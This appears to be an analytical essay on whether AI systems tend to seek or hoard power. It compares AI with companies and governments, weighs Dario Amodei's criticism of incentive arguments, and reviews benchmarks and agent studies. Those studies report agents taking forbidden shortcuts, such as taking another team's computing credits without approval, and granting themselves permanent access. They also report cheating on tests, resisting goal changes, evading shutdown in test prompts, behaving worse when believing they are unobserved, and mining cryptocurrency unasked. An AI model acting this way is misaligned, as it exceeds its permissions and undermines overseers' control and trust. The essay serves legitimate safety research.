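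Applied to companies, the argument for AI catastrophe would imply that they are likely to ruin humanity's future, which hardly anyone believes. Grace accepts that the argument identifies real problems with companies, but people have kept those problems more or less under control. So the argument proves too much unless AI systems differ from companies in a relevant way. She suggests some possible differences, such as companies being made up of people who can rein them in, or not being clever or consistent enough to take over. The case for AI catastrophe then depends on those differences, and anyone making it has to acknowledge this.

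This seems right as a criticism of the short version of the argument, which relies on little more than goals and intelligence.

### How a company differs from a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, had already answered comparisons like this in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He argues that how much an organisation gains by adding people depends on the task. Boeing's engineers can design a far better airliner together than any of them could alone, because they can divide the work. But if Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a worldwide team that voted on its moves. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, so companies often plan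 worse than their cleverest employee.

He finds that companies pursue convergent instrumental goals only some of the time. Some fight hard to survive, while others behave as if their executives were too lazy to respond to a competitor. There are also limits to what staff will do to keep a company going. Suppose a company would profit if somebody murdered a rival's chief executive. The people who arranged it would risk prison, while most of the gain would go to shareholders. This agency problem protects the public. Staff at a tobacco company may be willing to sell a product that kills customers, but they would presumably refuse a plan that would kill them too.

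Companies also have to deal with governments, customers and other companies of the same size, and the people they deal with think as fast as their own staff. The superintelligent machine Yudkowsky describes might think much faster, improve its own algorithms, and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It could then get so far ahead that it no longer needed to bargain with anyone.

Grace and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because she asks what the argument leaves out and he answers with a list of advantages an AI system would have. But his list describes a very advanced system, and some items, such as perfect cooperation between copies, are assumptions. An AI system with only a few of these advantages would be more like a company, so the record of companies would be more relevant to it.

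### Governments as the closer comparison

Companies may also be the wrong institutions to study. The US and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, and no company has a nuclear arsenal, partly because no government would allow it. The good behaviour of companies is therefore partly evidence of how they act under a stronger authority.

Governments have no such authority above them, and their record is less comforting. Several have taken almost complete control of their societies and killed millions of people. Governments have also built enormous arsenals. In the 1960s, analysts at the US Department of Defense calculated that 400 large warheads, if they reached their targets, would destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that another 400 would add only about a percentage point. The United States had about 31,000 warheads by 1967. It needed spares in case the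 Soviet Union struck first, and many of the warheads were for small battlefield weapons, but these reasons are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

No government has ever ruled the whole world. The United States probably came closest to having the chance between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't try. Its leaders may not have wanted to. They also had few bombs at first, faced a large Soviet army in Europe, and had voters who wanted their soldiers home. We can't tell from this case whether values or practical constraints held them back, and the same problem arises with people who don't stage coups.

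### Why the differences cut both ways

Defenders of the case for AI catastrophe can use the differences between companies and AI systems to explain why companies haven't taken over. But the same differences make hoarding by companies weaker evidence that AI systems will hoard.

| How institutions differ from a possible AI system | Why their hoarding is weaker support for the thesis | Why their restraint is weaker reassurance |
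|---|---|---|
| People run them | The people may hoard from inherited drives or to help their careers | The people may refuse to do serious harm |
| They plan poorly | Cash may pile up without anyone having decided that it should | They may miss chances that a better planner would take |
| They face equals | They may save only because rivals threaten them | Rivals and governments may be all that restrains them |

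Some invented numbers show how little reassurance is left. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that very capable AI systems would seize power if they could. They judge that companies would have stayed under control with probability 0.95 if AI systems are harmless in this respect and 0.9 if they aren't, since companies have people inside them and governments above them either way. After learning that companies have in fact stayed under control, they should put the chance at

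$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.49$$

A person who expects future AI systems to closely resemble companies, with human staff and strong competitors, should shift their view further. People who disagree about the analogy mostly disagree about how far apart those two probabilities are.

### Amodei's criticism of arguing from incentives

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to predicting AI behaviour from general incentives at all. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, includes a passage on a warning that he thinks other people have overstated. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

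As Amodei summarizes the argument that AI will seek power, developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model learns that power is useful and takes it from people in the real world. Amodei replies that a vague argument about incentives is not proof, and that neat theories about what a model will learn from its training often turn out to be wrong.

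He objects most to the assumption that a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". According to Anthropic's research, models pick up many humanlike motivations from the writing they first learn from, and later training mostly selects among these "personas". Training can also teach a model how to do a job, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. Similarly, a bookkeeper who has learned a standard procedure for balancing accounts usually follows it without considering alternatives such as bribing the auditor.

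Amodei objects to the claim that power-seeking is inevitable or can be shown to be likely from first principles. He still expects some of the strange behaviour that models develop to be persistent and destructive, and thinks a model could seek power simply because it has a power-hungry personality. Thorstad reaches a similar view through philosophy. He reads Gallow's results as showing that the argument needs substantial assumptions about what artificial agents are like, and suggests that a system's architecture may matter.

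In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of attacking a position his opponents don't hold. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says theorists discuss a machine that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to explain. Yudkowsky thinks a machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would act the same way. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and especially useful to an agent that isn't sure what it will want later.

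The number of goals probably matters more than Yudkowsky allows. Suppose each of an agent's goals has a 2% chance of being one that seizing power would directly violate, such as respect for other people's choices. An agent with one goal then has a 2% chance of having such a scruple. If it has 100 independent goals, the chance that at least one of them is a scruple is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

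But if each goal also has a 2% chance of being insatiable, there is an 87% chance that at least one gives the agent a use for unlimited resources. An agent with many goals could easily have both, and its behaviour would depend on which goal weighed more. Amodei is right that a mixture of motives makes behaviour harder to predict, but a mixture is not always safer than a single goal.

Mowshowitz also expects the complexity to disappear. He thinks a model's quirks are ways of coping with its limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced system would act close to optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. The comparison with experts supports only part of this. A chess grandmaster plays much better than she did as a beginner, but she hasn't lost her friendships or her dislike of cheating. Greater skill should make an AI system better at achieving its goals, which could include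 keeping its scruples.

Other critics of the essay argue that today's models are a poor guide to systems far more capable than people, and that a developer who builds a system that doesn't seek power may lose out to a developer who builds a stronger one that does. These are reasonable worries about where competition will lead, but they don't show that incentives alone determine a model's goals, which is the claim Amodei disputes.

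### What models may pick up from human writing

If Amodei is right about personas, human psychology becomes relevant again, because language models learn from the writing of people with inherited drives. That writing includes novels about tycoons, memoirs of wartime shortages, and a great deal of financial advice to build up savings and never touch the capital. Zador and LeCun were reassured that machines didn't evolve and so have no inherited drives, but a model could still learn to reproduce a miser's caution from these texts.

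The same writing also praises generosity, mocks greed, and sets out rules against taking more than a job requires. We can't tell from the mixture alone which habits a model will learn.

One of Amodei's examples looks more like a matter of character than of planning. Anthropic trained a model on tasks in which it could cheat, and told it not to. It cheated anyway, and began to behave destructively in other ways too, as though it had decided it was a bad person. When the company instead told the model that cheating was welcome, the destructive behavior stopped. Cheating was just as useful in both cases, so its usefulness can't explain the difference.

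Habits learned from text would make hoarding by AI systems harder to interpret. The leading models are all trained on much the same text, so if ten of them gathered spare money while doing ten different jobs, that shared text might be the reason. The same problem arises with churches and oil companies, which may hoard alike because people run both.

However, training can also produce something like a hoarder without using any human writing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simple agent that moved through mazes of keys and chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting as many keys as it could and only sometimes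 visited a chest.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a game in which agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. A shield destroyed any monster that ran into it, so all the monsters could be destroyed in a long game. In games of 200 steps, agents trained only on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Training on 100-step games was enough to fix the problem, because those agents had experienced what happens after the monsters are gone.

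These agents behaved much like Mill's lover of money, who keeps gathering a means after it has stopped being useful. Their behavior suggests that a means can become an end without a human mind, as long as gathering it has nearly always helped in the past. But they were very small systems, and a more capable agent might stop collecting keys once it had enough to open every chest.

### What language models say they would do

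In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They built InstrumentalEval, a test whose 76 prompts cover behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying, hacking and hiding unwanted actions. A second AI model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson gave this test to OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, showed instrumental behaviour on 25% of the prompts after learning from example answers, and on 38% after it was then trained on which answers were preferable. The rate peaked at 46% early in the last stage, when the model earned rewards for correct answers to problems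 in areas such as mathematics and coding, but fell to 12% by the end.

The peak is doubtful, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point, little better than the 50% expected if both had guessed at random. The fall is better supported, because the judges agreed on 88% of the final answers. The fall counts against the simple idea that more reinforcement learning leads to more instrumental behaviour. Rewards for correct mathematics may give a model little reason to seek money or avoid shutdown.

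Increasing the model's size had the opposite effect. The version with 32 billion parameters scored higher than the smaller one both after learning from examples (36%) and at the end of training (22%). But at the end, there were 13 prompts where only the larger model showed the behaviour and 5 where only the smaller one did, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

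InstrumentalEval is also a weak test of hoarding, because none of its six categories is solely about gathering resources. It records what a model writes, and some of its prompts are leading, such as one that asks the model to include steps that people might not notice.

### What AI agents take when they can act

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic office tasks on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the model could take some from another team without the required approval. In another, it could submit a job under an account with a larger computing quota than its own. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

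The agents took shortcuts mostly when shortcuts were useful. In the basic version, they did so in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, the number of runs with a shortcut rose to 37. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents used it in 17 runs if it helped and in 1 if it didn't. Telling the agents that the task was critically important made no difference. This pattern fits the instrumental reading better than it fits a general appetite for resources.

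An AI agent can break a rule to get resources without hoarding them. GLM-5.1 had safely cut its team's spending but was still 500 credits short, so it took exactly 500 from another team. In the same position, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 had no right to the credits, but taking them left it with no excess.

Another benchmark, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), measures how far agents exceed what a task requires. The researchers had seven leading models maintain a Linux computer. They worked out the minimum access and resources each task needed and looked for anything beyond that, such as an agent that sets up secure logins and also gives itself permanent access. In some runs they warned the agent that it would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Over 2,800 tasks, after correcting for AI judges that flagged too much,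 they estimated that the models sought power in 0% to about 5% of tasks, depending on the model. Cheating on the tests and resisting changes to their goals were bigger problems.

Agents are less careful about access when a broader tool is convenient. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 scenarios, each offering an agent six tools that could do the job. Three of the six had wider powers than the job required, for example a tool that could read a whole company's files when the user had asked only about a calendar. Six of the models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios.

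Agents chose powerful tools more often after narrow ones failed. The researchers made the narrow tools fail at times for unrelated reasons, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, although a third narrow tool was still available. This is arguably ordinary caution. An agent that has seen two narrow tools fail may reasonably doubt the third, much as a company that has just been refused a loan may want more cash. *FORTIS* (2026) likewise found agents using a tool with access to everything when several calls to a narrow one would have worked. In both studies the agents used more access than they needed, but neither study measured whether they would keep that access for later.

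The results are mixed on whether excess grows with capability. In the tool study, two small models did worst, at 65% and 56%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. In the office jobs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut, but two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts taken. The larger OLMo-3 scored higher than the smaller one. Small models may take too much access through carelessness. More capable models may avoid this but notice useful shortcuts more quickly. If so, a single score would hide two opposite trends.

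The rates may also be lower than they would be outside tests. Amodei writes that one of Anthropic's models could tell when it was being tested, and that a test model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal state to make it believe it was not being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The agents also had little to gain. Tarsney expects power to tempt most agents when they could get nearly all of it, which an office simulation cannot offer.

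One team of developers has reported that an agent it was training diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency without being asked to, and outside any planned test.

Tests in which a model runs a simulated business for profit don't help answer this question, because money is the assigned goal. For the result to count as evidence of convergence, the agent would have to gather money while pursuing some other goal.

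### An experiment on excess holding

None of these studies compares what an agent holds with the prudent reserve. The nearest attempt, in the Linux tasks, compared holdings with the minimum that each task required, but an agent with uncertain needs should hold more than the minimum. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents, counts actions as power-seeking if they aim at more resources than short-term survival requires, which would make storing food for the winter power-seeking.

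A better experiment would use a job in which the researchers set the prudent reserve themselves. Suppose an agent has 30 days to catalogue a library's old photographs. Each day the work needs anything from 0 to 100 hours of computing time, with every amount equally likely. Each morning the agent can draw hours from a shared pool or return them, and it keeps any it doesn't use. It loses 20 points for every hour it is short. If it also loses 2 points a day for every hour it holds, the prudent reserve is 90 hours. If it loses 15 points instead of 2, the reserve is 25 hours.

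Testing an agent at both prices would distinguish a liking for resources from error. An agent with the same bias as the people in the stocking experiments would hold too many hours when the price is 25 and too few when it is 90, while an agent that liked having hours would hold too many at both prices. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Type of agent | Hours held when the reserve is 25 | Hours held when the reserve is 90 | Hours held after the last photograph |
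|---|---|---|---|
| Plans correctly | 25 | 90 | 0 |
| Drifts towards the average need | 35 | 75 | 0 |
| Likes to have hours | 60 | 110 | 110 |

The last column matters most because once the agent knows that the work is over, the hours are useless and still lose it points, so any that it keeps are excess. The shared pool would have to be large, because when a resource is scarce, an agent that wants it as a means can behave like one that wants it as an end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this point about the maze with keys and chests. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that seeks keys and one that seeks chests behave almost alike, but with 10 keys and 3 chests they mostly behave differently.

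The researchers should then repeat the experiment with unrelated goals, such as planning bus routes or checking proofs, to see whether the excess appears across all of them. They should also change the name of the resource. If an agent hoards dollars but not an equally useful invented unit, it probably learned to hoard from human writing. To test the effect of capability, they could compare models of different sizes from the same family, and copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

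The instructions shouldn't mention how much to hold, or the experiment would measure obedience. Even then, as with company accounts, a large reserve might be prudent. If an agent cared more about finishing the catalogue than about its points, a missing hour would matter more to it than losing 20 points, and it would have good reason to hold more than 90 hours. Two checks would still work, because no agent could need more than 100 hours on a day when it could top up its reserve the next morning, or any hours after the last photograph.

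The experiment would also need many runs. Each model had 168 runs in the office jobs, and a model that took shortcuts 1.8% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of taking none in that many. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in a thousand runs, researchers would need about 3,000 runs. They can restart an AI agent from the same point that many times, but they can't do this with a human finance director.
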